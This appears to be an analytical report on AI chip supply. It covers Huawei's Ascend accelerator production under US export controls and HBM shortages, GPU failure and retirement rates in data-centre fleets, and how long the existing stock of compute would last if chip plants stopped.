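After the American toolmakers left, Chinese fabs kept running partly because other vendors stayed. Huawei, which designs the Ascend accelerators, lost more, because TSMC stopped making its logic dies and the United States later banned the sale of HBM to China. Yet Huawei made more accelerators in 2025 than in 2024, and probably more again in 2026. It relied on stockpiles at first, then designed a chip around memory it could still get.

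### Two cutoffs

TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020, according to the industry forum SemiWiki. SK Hynix says it has not supplied Huawei since that year either (Stan, 2026, *HBM smuggling*). Huawei turned to SMIC, which struggled to start production of Ascend dies. In 2024 Huawei got around the ban by buying about $500 million of TSMC's 7 nm wafers through the intermediary Sophgo, Epoch AI reports. TSMC halted shipments to Sophgo after a diverted die was discovered, according to Particle News' *Teardowns find TSMC and Samsung parts in Huawei AI chips*.

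Such a purchase is now harder to repeat. Since November 2026, a US rule has required fabs and packaging companies to get a licence before transferring certain advanced chips for designers that Washington has not approved or authorised (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026).

On 2 December 2024 the US Commerce Department announced controls on HBM and gave companies until 31 December to comply. Its earlier controls on AI hardware had concentrated on processors (Mondaq, *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*). In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, written for SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in December, out of 11.4 million that it supplied directly. Other suppliers and routes brought China's total to 13 million.

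Assuming a fifth of packages fail, those 7 million stacks were enough for about 700,000 of Huawei's main accelerator, the 910C. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to make 653,000 of them in 2025, so one month of buying covered a year's expected production. China could buy this much because the press had reported the planned controls for months and because Samsung, which had failed to win orders from Western accelerator designers, had memory to sell. A buyer with a month's warning in 2026 would have found the HBM makers effectively sold out.

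TechInsights later took several 910Cs apart and found TSMC dies and older HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). The teardowns confirm where the parts came from but not how many Huawei had. SemiAnalysis estimated the size of both the die and HBM stockpiles, putting the latter at 13 million stacks. Epoch AI's later calculation starts from the same HBM figure, so it is not an independent check.

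### Which stockpile ran out first

A 910C contains two logic dies and 128 GB of HBM, or eight 16 GB stacks. The older 910B has one die and four stacks. The number of accelerators that a stockpile can support is:

accelerators = parts in stock ÷ parts per accelerator × share of packages that work

Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei stockpiled 2.9 million TSMC dies. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* calculates that these could make 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs, which leaves no allowance for packaging failures. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of packages work and that Huawei got 80% of the stockpiled HBM.

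The table below uses the 80% packaging figure. It subtracts the parts Huawei would have used by the end of 2025, based on Patel and colleagues' estimates of 507,000 accelerators made in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. It treats all of the 2024 accelerators as 910Bs, although the source says only that most were, and it assumes that no new parts arrived.

| Stockpile | Size | 910Cs it could make | Left at end of 2025 | Empty at 2025's rate of use |
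|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC dies | 2.9 million | 1.16 million | 0.4 million | March 2026 |
| HBM, if Huawei got 80% | 10.4 million stacks | 1.04 million | 0.6 million | January 2026 |
| HBM, if Huawei got all of it | 13 million stacks | 1.30 million | 3.2 million | June 2026 |

The two stockpiles were enough for almost the same number of accelerators. HBM would have run out first if Huawei got 80% of it, but dies would have run out first if Huawei got all of it. SMIC could make more dies, while Chinese companies could make very little HBM. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have capacity for 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of 2025. Even if only 20% of the dies worked, 20,000 of those wafers a month would supply about 3.7 million working dies a year, enough for nearly 1.5 million 910Cs.

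The supply of HBM therefore limited Huawei's accelerator production. Patel and colleagues estimated that with enough HBM for all the available dies, Huawei could have made 1,175,000 accelerators in 2025 instead of 805,000.

They expected the foreign HBM to run out by the end of 2025. Epoch AI puts the date later because it counts only production from late 2024 onwards against the stockpile. It estimates that Huawei entered 2026 with enough stockpiled HBM for 280,000 more 910Cs and would use it up that year.

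### Output in 2025 and 2026

The estimates for 2025 agree closely. The market research firm IDC puts Huawei's shipments in China at about 812,000 AI accelerators, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. Patel and colleagues reject a reported figure of 200,000 as far too low. The estimates for 2026 differ by a factor of five or more, mainly because they make different assumptions about memory.

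| Year | Ascend accelerators | Who made the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 800,000 | Epoch AI |
| 2025 | 805,000 | Patel and colleagues |
| 2025 | 812,000 | IDC |
| 2026 | 250,000–300,000, with Chinese HBM only | Patel and colleagues, forecast in September 2025 |
| 2026 | About 1 million | A report cited by Particle News |
| 2026 | 1.5 million | Epoch AI |
| 2026 | 1.5 million | Huawei's own expectation, according to the Wall Street Journal |

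Epoch AI builds its estimate for 2026 by matching each chip to the memory it could use.

| Accelerator | Source of memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Lower-bandwidth memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled Korean HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimates highly speculative. The 750,000 figure for the 950PR is Huawei's reported production target, so actual production could be lower.

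Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 accelerators with Chinese HBM is close to what Patel and colleagues forecast a year earlier, but the two totals differ widely, mostly because of the 950PR. Patel and colleagues had considered slower memory as a workaround but thought it unsuitable for leading language models. Huawei specialised the 950PR for the first stage of answering a request, when the model processes the whole prompt. This stage takes a lot of arithmetic, while writing the answer piece by piece depends more on memory bandwidth. The 950PR has as much memory as the 910C but half the bandwidth.

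Huawei also made its logic dies smaller, probably because SMIC's yields are poor. The 910C has two dies of about 665 mm² each, and the 950 has two of about 400 mm². Epoch AI illustrates how yield falls with die size using a phone chip of 137 mm² and an assumed yield of 70%, which gives:

yield = 0.7^(die area in mm² ÷ 137)

The yield would be about 18% for the 910C's 665 mm² die and about 35% for the 950's 400 mm² die. More of the smaller dies also fit on each wafer, so a wafer would supply about 3.5 times as many good dies for the 950 as for the 910C.

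The newer 950 does less arithmetic than the 910C, however. Epoch AI's figures imply that a 910C counts as about 0.8 H100 equivalents (H100e) and a 950 as about 0.5. If a 910B is half a 910C, Huawei's output rose about 50%, from about 0.58 million H100e in 2025 to 0.88 million in 2026, while the number of accelerators rose nearly 90%. The 2026 total is less than 4% of the 23 million H100e that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce.

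Huawei's revenue forecast is a rough check on Epoch AI's chip estimates. The company expected about $12 billion from AI processors in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. At the start of the year, a 950PR cost roughly 60,000 yuan and a 910C about 90,000, according to The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*. At those prices, the number of these two chips that Epoch AI estimates would be worth about $12.4 billion, before counting the 950DT. Huawei may sell to large customers for less, or it may have expected to sell fewer chips in 2026 than Epoch AI estimates.

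### HBM made in China

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest maker of ordinary memory, is the country's main hope for replacing Korean HBM. As of late November 2026, no Chinese company could make HBM in volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*. CXMT has sent samples of HBM3E, which Nvidia's Blackwell generation uses, to several Chinese designers and plans limited production by the end of the year. Only 20–30% of these chips work, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, and in tests they performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation. A smaller company, XMC, has been building an HBM line since early 2024, but nobody has confirmed any production.

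This makes Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 accelerators with Chinese HBM in 2026 look high. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's projection that CXMT will raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month by the end of 2026, and allows five months for a wafer to become a finished accelerator. If CXMT is only now reaching limited production, many of those accelerators will probably ship in 2027.

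Delivery times also point to a shortage. UDN's *華為新 AI 晶片訂單爆發 昇騰 950DT 交貨已排到明年下半年* reported in December that some 950DTs ordered in the previous two months would not arrive until the second half of 2027. Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, expected large-scale deliveries of systems built around the chip to begin at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. By September, quoted prices for 950DT cards had risen 20–50% in two months, an increase that Reuters' sources attributed to the cost of HBM.

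Huawei designs its own HBM but does not say who makes it. It calls the 950PR's memory HiBL 1.0 and the 950DT's HiZQ 2.0. Epoch AI suspects that HiBL is not true HBM, partly because the memory is too far from the logic dies in a photograph said to show the chip, but Tom's Hardware lists HiBL as HBM. Huawei is due to present another HBM design at a chip conference in February 2027, according to すまほん!!'s *米規制で入手しにくい部品を自前で。ファーウェイ、AI用メモリー「HBM」新設計* (2026). Huawei still needs a manufacturer, but having its own design would make it easier to switch from one to another.

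Huawei's next accelerator, the 960DT, will have 288 GB of memory, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). That is three times as much as the 96 GB version of the 950DT that Epoch AI assumes for 2026, so the same supply of HBM would be enough for only a third as many accelerators. Huawei has also moved the launch of its 960 training chip forward by three quarters, but admits that supply can't keep up with demand (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026).

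Huawei has told some customers that the 960DT will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked some to find the memory themselves, according to a report by The Information that Stan cites in TNW. TNW did not verify the report, but it would be consistent with Huawei not expecting enough Chinese HBM in early 2027.

### How many years replacement takes

SMIC took about five years to replace TSMC as a supplier of Ascend dies, counting from September 2020 to the end of 2025, when Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to stop being the bottleneck. Even then, SMIC made up for the lost quantity of dies but not their quality. Epoch AI puts SMIC's best process in mass production at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, about half the density of the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin.

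Replacing Korean HBM could take Huawei about four years. Two years after the ban, CXMT is only starting limited production. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei used only HBM from CXMT and XMC, it would produce just under 1 million H100e a year in 2028. That is about what it made in 2026 from stockpiled, smuggled, Chinese and lower-bandwidth memory. The estimate assumes that CXMT expands as planned and that Huawei gets 65% of CXMT's HBM, though other Chinese chip designers want more of it.

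By then logic may again be the larger handicap. Epoch AI compares Nvidia's output with Huawei's output using only Chinese HBM, and splits the gap into two factors, the amount of usable HBM and the compute produced per gigabyte. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte, so it produces nearly 200 times as much compute. In 2028 it has 11 times as much HBM and gets 9 times as much compute from each gigabyte, so the gap is about 100 times. More Chinese HBM would reduce the first factor, but reducing the second depends largely on better logic and packaging.

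Huawei's experience may overstate how long other companies would need to replace lost supply after a shock, because its suppliers faced controls on chipmaking equipment. But the factories Huawei had lost access to were still running, so it could buy their output through intermediaries while SMIC and CXMT caught up. Companies would not have that option if plants in Taiwan or South Korea stopped altogether.

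## Deployed fleets: how fast accelerators fail and go out of date

If chip plants in Taiwan or South Korea stopped, AI companies would have to rely on the accelerators already in data centres. Some of those would fail permanently, and owners would retire others in favour of newer chips that do more work on the same electricity. Many more would stop for minutes or days until someone reset or repaired them. Only permanent failure and retirement shrink the installed stock, but operators mostly publish data on interruptions, because these delay their training runs.

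### Interruptions in large training runs

Meta trained its largest Llama 3 language model on 16,384 H100s. The accelerators in such a run work in step, so when one fails, the whole job stops and restarts from the last saved copy of the model. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days. Of these, 419 were unplanned, about one every three hours, and Meta traced roughly 78% of the unplanned ones to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) gives the shares for the main parts as 30.1% for GPUs and the links between them, and 17.2% for HBM. The run still spent more than 90% of its time on useful training.

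A later Meta paper, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers for a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs. The Llama 3 run had 3.8, assuming the usual eight GPUs per server. Faulty GPU computation used to be the top cause of interruptions but now accounts for 7.4%. The paper attributes the drop to specific fixes and to quickly isolating GPUs that misbehave. HBM is now the top cause, at 22.9%.

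Other operators count far more events. ByteRobust, the Chinese company ByteDance's system for managing training, detected 38,236 explicit failures on 9,600 GPUs in three months, plus 5,948 in which the job slowed or went wrong without an error message. Most of these failures can't have destroyed a GPU, because losing one each time would have emptied the cluster within three weeks, and the cluster spent 97% of its time training.

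### Counting replacements on the Delta supercomputer

The best published count of real losses comes from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 448 A100s (Nvidia's 2020 generation) over 895 days and 608 H100s over 146 days. It counts critical errors in Delta's logs, meaning errors that can crash a job and need staff to step in. The A100s had 14,821 and the H100s 1,821. Over the same periods, the operators replaced four A100s that would no longer start and two H100s whose memory had failed.

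To turn replacements into a yearly rate:

annual loss = (replacements ÷ accelerators) × (365 ÷ days observed)

This gives about 0.4% a year for the A100s and 0.8% for the H100s. Six replacements are too few for a precise rate. If failures are independent, the 95% intervals are 0.1% to 0.9% for the A100s and 0.1% to 3% for the H100s. Delta's chips are also used less heavily than those at an AI company. In an early version of the study, the A100s were busy about half the time and the newly installed H100s about a fifth.

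The table puts each count on the same scale. Delta had about 900 critical errors for every H100 that its operators replaced, and about 3,700 for every A100 they replaced.

| Fleet | Event | Events per 100 accelerators a year |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, 9,600 GPUs | Detected failure | 1,840 |
| Delta, A100 | Critical error | 1,350 |
| Delta, H100 | Critical error | 750 |
| Llama 3 run, H100 | Unexpected interruption | 17 |
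| Meta, about 32,000 GPUs | Interruption | 10 |
| Llama 3 run, H100 | Interruption from a GPU or its HBM | 8.2 |
| Meta, about 32,000 GPUs | Interruption from a GPU or its HBM | 3.3 |
| Delta, H100 | Replacement | 0.8 |
| Delta, A100 | Replacement | 0.4 |

### Why most interruptions are not losses

Many interruptions have causes other than a broken accelerator. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, software bugs, maintenance, operating-system faults and system reboots caused about a quarter of interruptions. Rebooting the server usually cleared the operating-system faults. Operators also remove servers as a precaution, so the number of servers out of service does not match the number of defects, as *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) points out.

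A single bad machine can also cause many interruptions. Salpekar and colleagues' team traced 37 interruptions from corrupted numbers to just seven servers.

Accelerators can also recover from some hardware faults. When an H100 finds a memory error it cannot correct, it tries to replace the faulty row of memory with a spare. If that fails, it can stop the affected job and block the bad addresses. Cui and colleagues found that these mechanisms limited the damage in 92% of cases. Most other critical errors need a reset or a reboot, but Delta's GPU servers were still available more than 99% of the time.

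To estimate permanent losses from a training log:

annual loss = interruptions per accelerator per year × share that the accelerator caused × share that ended in replacement

Meta's 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day come to 0.105 per accelerator a year. GPUs and their memory caused about 31% of these, or 0.033 per accelerator a year. Meta does not publish the share of these interruptions that destroyed an accelerator, but data from Delta provide a rough substitute. The H100 error rate there implies 24 uncorrectable memory errors, and the operators replaced two chips, or one for every 12 errors. At that ratio, Meta would permanently lose about 0.3% of its accelerators a year. If every GPU or memory interruption had destroyed an accelerator, the loss would be 3.3% a year.

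The true figure could still fall outside that range. Accelerators that die while idle or during a health check never interrupt a job, and Meta classifies some GPU faults as connection errors. *ReviveMoE* (2026) says IBM reported hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month, with many of the failures needing repair by the vendor. If IBM was counting eight-GPU servers and each failure involved one GPU, then 3–7.5% of its GPUs needed attention each year. Some of those would have returned to service after repair.

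### What wears out

HBM is the weakest part of recent accelerators. On Delta, an H100 had uncorrectable memory errors about three times as often as an A100, mainly because it has 96 GB of memory instead of 40 GB. Cui and colleagues suspect that two other causes are lower signalling voltages and additional memory stacks, which make heat harder to remove. Both chips are limited to 512 spare rows, but within 146 days some H100s had no spare row left where they needed one, which never happened to an A100. If errors per gigabyte stay the same, a B300 with 288 GB will have three times as many errors as Delta's H100s.

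Heat causes other failures. As a chip warms and cools, its materials expand by different amounts, which strains the solder joints and connectors. Cui and colleagues cite this as one reason GPUs lose contact with the server. Training makes the temperature swings worse, because thousands of GPUs pause and restart together whenever they save a copy of the model. Heat also ages the power circuits beside the chip.

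*LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites evidence that heavy training can bring out manufacturing defects that factory tests would miss. Chips with these defects tend to fail early, so a fleet that stops receiving new chips should have fewer failures after the first year or so, until ordinary wear sets in.

Cooling systems, cables and optical links (which carry data between servers as light) also fail, but operators can replace them without scrapping the accelerator. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, network switches and cables caused 5.3% of interruptions and cooling systems caused 0.3%.

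### Making accelerators last longer

Operators already keep spares. The developers of K2, an open language model, trained it on 60 servers with four in reserve, and had hardware trouble almost every week (*LLM360 K2*, 2025). Spare accelerators keep a job running but don't add to the installed stock, because they are already part of it.

Operators can also catch failing chips early. ByteDance uses a system that warns when a GPU is about to run out of spare memory rows. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) reports that 80% of the system's alerts proved right within two days. An operator short of chips could keep a flagged GPU in use for longer by moving it to small jobs that are easy to restart.

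Running chips cooler slows the kinds of wear that heat drives. Engineers usually estimate the gain with the Arrhenius equation:

gain in lifetime = e^((E ÷ k) × (1 ÷ T_cool − 1 ÷ T_hot))

T is the chip's temperature in kelvin, k is Boltzmann's constant, and E is an energy that depends on the type of wear. If E is 0.7 electronvolts, a common assumption, cooling a chip from 85°C to 75°C makes it last about 1.9 times as long. The equation does not cover cracked solder, which depends on how often the temperature changes.

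Operators can also run chips cooler by lowering clock speeds. Cutting a chip's clock and voltage by 10% each reduces most of its power draw by about 27%, but it also reduces the chip's compute by up to 10% from the first day. If 2.5% of accelerators fail each year and cooler running halves that, the operator saves 1.25 points a year and needs eight years to make up a 10% loss of compute. Better cooling is preferable where it is available. Lower clocks make more sense for inference, where memory speed is often the limit and a slower chip loses less output.

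### When the replacement parts come from the lost region

Losing Taiwan's chip production would disrupt accelerator repairs more than server repairs. An ordinary repair shop cannot replace a single memory stack inside a finished package, so a permanent memory fault usually means a new package. The TSMC lines that make those packages would have stopped. Vendors would have some replacement modules in stock, but they could also sell these as new accelerators.

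Operators could still take modules from one server to complete others. This matters because accelerators work in groups. If 2.5% fail in a year, about 18% of eight-GPU servers and 84% of 72-GPU racks will have at least one dead GPU. An operator that shut down every incomplete eight-GPU server would lose about 18% of its accelerators, while one that moved working modules between servers would lose little more than the 2.5% that had failed. Moving modules would be harder for a company with small numbers of several generations of chips, because the modules have to be of the same type.

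The other parts come from more places. Taiwanese companies make many of the power supplies, boards and cooling parts for servers, often in plants outside Taiwan. Losing South Korea's output would also remove much of the world's supply of flash memory, which data centres need for storage drives. Drives caused 4.4% of the interruptions in Meta's job, though Salpekar and colleagues attribute the increase to a software bug. Operators could take drives and power supplies from other servers, as Chinese fabs have done with lithography machines.

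### The dispute over service life

Companies retire many machines that still work, and accountants have to estimate when. A company spreads a server's cost over its expected useful life, so a longer estimate means a smaller expense each year. Many large technology companies lengthened their estimates between 2020 and 2024, according to the National Law Review. In 2025 Amazon shortened its estimate for some servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, according to 李's *AI支出热潮是否正在埋下“贬值定时炸弹”？*. Meta extended its estimate for most servers to 5.5 years, which reduced its 2025 depreciation by $2.92 billion.

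Critics think these lives are too long. The investor Michael Burry argues for two to three years and estimates that the largest companies will understate their depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Brightman argues for about three years, according to Fortune (2026). Nvidia replies that its customers depreciate the chips over four to six years because they find the chips last that long. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2026 that software can keep old hardware productive for longer.

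Old chips are still in use. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) tracks 41,208 A100s in known clusters. The number of research papers that mention the A100 was almost unchanged from 2025 to 2026, six years after its launch, while mentions of the V100, released in 2017, fell by 34%. Papers are a poor guide to what companies use, though, since universities often keep equipment that a cloud provider would replace. Feeley (2026), in *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next*, quotes Mark Zuckerberg as saying that Meta will probably go on using GPUs after it has written them off, and that an H100 is worth more than it was a year ago. He has an interest in the value of Meta's chips, but rising rents for old accelerators support his claims.

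Rajgopal (2026) points out in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that old chips that still work do not prove the accounting right. For a supply shock, it matters more that wrong accounting does not prove the chips will go out of use. Brightman counts a chip as obsolete when its revenue no longer covers its purchase cost, running cost and cost of capital. But a company that owns a chip has already spent the purchase money, so it makes sense to run the chip as long as the revenue covers the running cost. Burry and Brightman could therefore be right that many accelerators will never pay for themselves, and those accelerators could still be running ten years later.

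Suppose that production stopped after deliveries had doubled every year, and that owners scrapped every accelerator at exactly three years old. A seventh of the fleet would go in the first year after the stop, two-sevenths in the second and the remaining four-sevenths in the third.

### Why chips stop going out of date

Owners mostly retire working accelerators because something better could use the same space and power. For a data centre with no spare electricity, a replacement pays when:

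p × n − c > p × o

Here p is the price of a unit of compute, n and o are the amounts of compute that the new and old chips produce per kilowatt, and c is the yearly cost of owning the new chips, per kilowatt. Electricity costs the same for both, so it cancels out. If the old chips earn $10,000 a year per kilowatt, and the new ones earn $30,000 but cost $12,000 to own, the owner gains $8,000 a year per kilowatt by switching.

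When no new chips are for sale, owners can only keep their old ones running or switch them off. An H100 that rents for $2 an hour would cover its electricity costs until the rent fell by about 94%, and after a shock rents would be more likely to rise. According to SiliconANGLE, companies already move older GPUs from training to inference and internal work, so a chip that is too slow for the newest models can still be used.

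Companies would still retire some accelerators during a supply shock. In a partial shock, new accelerators would keep arriving, and a company short of power would remove old ones to make room, though it could sell them to someone with spare power. Even after a complete stop, chips already in the pipeline would arrive for months. Chip designers also eventually stop updating the software for old products, and models may outgrow the memory on the oldest chips. But these cases affect few chips, because the installed stock has grown so fast that most of it is young.

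### Low, central and high attrition rates

Nobody has published a replacement rate for a large commercial fleet, so the rates below combine the evidence above with judgement. They apply to the first few years after a complete stop in new supply.

| Case | Accelerators that fail for good | Working accelerators idle for lack of other parts | Retired as out of date | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
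| Low | 1% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Central | 2.5% | 1.5% | 1% | 5% |
| High | 8% | 4% | 3% | 15% |

The low case rounds up Delta's replacement rates and assumes that ordinary server parts keep arriving. The central case triples Delta's 0.8% rate for H100s, because both lost H100s had memory faults and a B300 has three times as much memory. Much of the fleet has less memory than a B300, so tripling the rate also allows for some heavier use. The figures for missing parts and retirement are guesses. The high case assumes that every interruption from a GPU or its HBM in the Llama 3 run destroyed an accelerator, which is almost certainly too pessimistic. It also assumes that operators are slow to share parts between servers.

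Some sources give higher rates. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes that 30% of compute is lost each year, based on Titan, an American supercomputer whose 18,688 GPUs lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) reports that the cluster training BLOOM, an open language model, lost one or two of its 384 GPUs a week. That is 14–27% a year, though some of those GPUs may have been repairable.

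Titan's record looks more like a bad batch than normal ageing, because the GPUs installed in 2017 as replacements lasted much longer. Delta replaced four of its A100s in 895 days, but would have lost more than 200 at a rate of 30% a year. But a few Nvidia designs make up much of the world's installed stock, so a hidden flaw in one of them could push attrition well above 15% while no replacements were available.

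## A complete stop worked through: how long existing chips would last

If every plant that makes accelerators stopped on the same day, 95% of the chips already in data centres would still be running a year later, assuming the central attrition rate of 5% a year. But the world's stock of accelerators has been more than tripling every year, so by then the world would have only about 29% of the compute it would have had without the stoppage.

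Nobody has published a model of a complete stop in chip supply. The tables below are simple calculations from Epoch AI's estimates, Nvidia's accounts and the attrition rates of 1%, 5% and 15% estimated above.

### The size and growth of the stock

Epoch AI's count of AI chips sold worldwide passed 15 million H100e in data released on 8 January 2026 (date from The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026)). Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), published in May, puts the total at about 20 million at the end of 2025. The January figure probably covers sales only through September 2025. Epoch AI's later estimate for the end of that month is about 16 million, and the fourth-quarter sales in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* add up to another 4.5 million.

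Not all of the chips sold by then were in use. About 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 if chips go into use one quarter after sale, or about 12 million if they take two quarters.

*Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that total capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. At that rate, capacity would reach 66 million H100e by the end of 2026, or 54 to 82 million across the interval.

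Epoch AI's forecast of 23 million H100e from Nvidia in 2026 suggests growth at the low end of that range. If Nvidia kept the 65% share of sales it had in late 2025, all designers together would make about 35 million, and the stock would end the year near 55 million, about 2.8 times its size at the start.

If the starting figure were off by a factor of 1.5, the usual margin in Epoch AI's estimates, the error would equal about four months of growth. The percentages below would not change, because each compares the stock with its own starting size or trend.

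### The stock after the stop

Let S be the stock on the day of the stop, a the share lost each year, G the yearly growth factor before the stop, and t the number of years since. Then:

stock = S × (1 − a)^t

share of trend = ((1 − a) ÷ G)^t

With 5% attrition and 3.3-fold annual growth on trend, the world would have 0.95 ÷ 3.3, or 29%, of its trend level of compute one year after a complete stop. Epoch AI does not subtract retirements when it measures growth, but this hardly affects the result, because losing a constant share of the stock each year makes the stock smaller without changing how fast it grows.

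The table sets the stock on the day of the stop at 100. The main figures use 5% attrition and 3.3-fold growth, and the brackets show the range of results for attrition from 15% to 1%. The last column keeps attrition at 5% and varies growth from 4.1-fold to 2.7-fold.

| Months after the stop | Trend without the shock | Stock left | Share of trend | Share of trend if growth differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
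| 3 | 135 | 99 (96–100) | 73% (71–74%) | 69–77% |
| 6 | 182 | 97 (92–99) | 54% (51–55%) | 48–59% |
| 12 | 330 | 95 (85–99) | 29% (26–30%) | 23–35% |
| 24 | 1,089 | 90 (72–98) | 8% (7–9%) | 5–12% |
| 36 | 3,594 | 86 (61–97) | 2.4% (1.7–2.7%) | 1.2–4.4% |

The last two rows compare the stock with a trend that probably would not have continued even without a stop. By the third year, growing 3.3-fold a year would require adding about 36 times as much compute a year as in 2026. Epoch AI says chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so spending would have to rise about 16-fold. It expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, which is almost 1% of world output. A 16-fold rise would take that share to around 15%.

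The loss is smaller when measured against a slower growth trend. Nvidia expects its revenue to grow by 75% in its fiscal 2028, which covers most of calendar 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). With chips 30% more cost-effective, that would buy about 2.3 times as much new compute as the year before. Suppose the whole industry grows at this rate in 2027, from a stock of 55 million and 2026 production of 35 million, and spending then stays flat while chips keep improving. The stock would grow 2.4-fold after one year, 4.3-fold after two and 6.8-fold after three. If production stopped instead, the surviving chips would provide 39%, 21% and 13% of the compute expected under this trend.

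### What the pipeline adds

Chips already in the pipeline would delay the effect of a stop. Chip designers hold some of them, and customers hold accelerators they have not yet switched on.

At 3.3-fold growth a year, the stock gains about 2.3% a week, so even a few weeks of stored output would increase it substantially. Eight weeks' worth of sales held in storage would add about 20%.

Nvidia's accounts give an idea of how many weeks the designers hold. In its report for the quarter to April, Nvidia (2026) split its inventory into raw materials, work in process and finished goods. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* gives a total for July. Dividing inventory by the cost of what Nvidia sold in the following quarter turns it into weeks of sales:

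weeks of sales = inventory ÷ (next quarter's cost of sales ÷ 13)

| Date in 2026 | Raw materials | Work in process | Finished goods | Total | Next quarter's cost of sales | Weeks of sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 January | $3.8 billion | $8.8 billion | $8.8 billion | $21.4 billion | $20.5 billion | 13.6 |
| 26 April | $6.6 billion | $9.9 billion | $9.2 billion | $25.8 billion | $24.1 billion | 13.9 |
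| 26 July | – | – | – | $31.6 billion | $29.2 billion | 14.1 |

The cost in the last row comes from the revenue and gross margin that Nvidia reported in November. Inventory grew by almost half between January and July, but sales grew as fast, so the buffer stayed at about 14 weeks.

Fourteen weeks is a rough measure. Some of the inventory is graphics cards, networking equipment or old products that Nvidia may never sell. Nvidia also values a half-made accelerator at only part of its final cost, so the dollar figures understate the number of unfinished units. Nvidia said the increase in July was to prepare for its Rubin generation.

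The amount of this inventory that could become working accelerators depends on which plants have stopped. In April, finished goods covered about 5 weeks of sales, work in process about 5 and raw materials about 4. Epoch AI assumes that 70% of the unfinished units have already entered packaging. If so, and if raw materials are mostly parts that have not, about 9 weeks of sales were either finished or in packaging. That is close to the 8 weeks Epoch AI allows between the start of packaging and a sale.

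| What stops | What Nvidia could still sell | Weeks of sales | Added to the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging, with or without the other plants | Finished accelerators | 5 | 12% |
| HBM only | Finished accelerators, packages that already hold memory, and loose dies if there is spare memory for them | 9–14 | 23–38% |
| Logic wafers only | Finished accelerators, packages on the line, and every finished die | Up to 14 | Up to 38% |

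A loss of packaging is therefore the worst case in the short run, because unfinished chips could not be completed. Dies and memory would pile up, so output could recover quickly once packaging lines restarted. The effect of losing HBM would depend on how much memory Nvidia has bought ahead. Its raw materials inventory rose by 75% between January and April. The increase may have been mostly memory, but Nvidia does not publish a breakdown.

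The percentages in the last column also assume that Google, Amazon and the other designers hold as many weeks of stock as Nvidia. Nvidia made about two-thirds of the compute sold in late 2025, so if the others held no stock, the additions would be about a third smaller.

Nvidia's orders with suppliers are much larger than its inventory, but they would not help because suppliers have yet to make the parts and could not do so with their plants stopped. The orders rose from $119 billion in April to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October, mostly for memory.

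Chips that customers have bought but not yet switched on may be a larger buffer than the inventory. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes a delay of half a quarter to two quarters between a chip's sale and its first use, with one quarter as the middle value. On that basis, about 69% of Google's accelerators and about 74% of Meta's were running at the end of 2025.

The delay seems to be getting shorter. According to Epoch AI, the cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late that year said it happened "within weeks". Nvidia says its largest customers brought Rubin systems into production in about a month, half the time the previous generation took. Both companies have reason to advertise speed, and when a server maker buys the chips first, the sale may come well before delivery. Quicker installation leaves fewer chips waiting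 to be installed when a shock hits.

### Keeping today's service, and keeping up with demand

Existing chips would last for years if "survival" means that people keep the AI service they had on the day of the stop, but less than a year if it means that compute keeps pace with growing demand.

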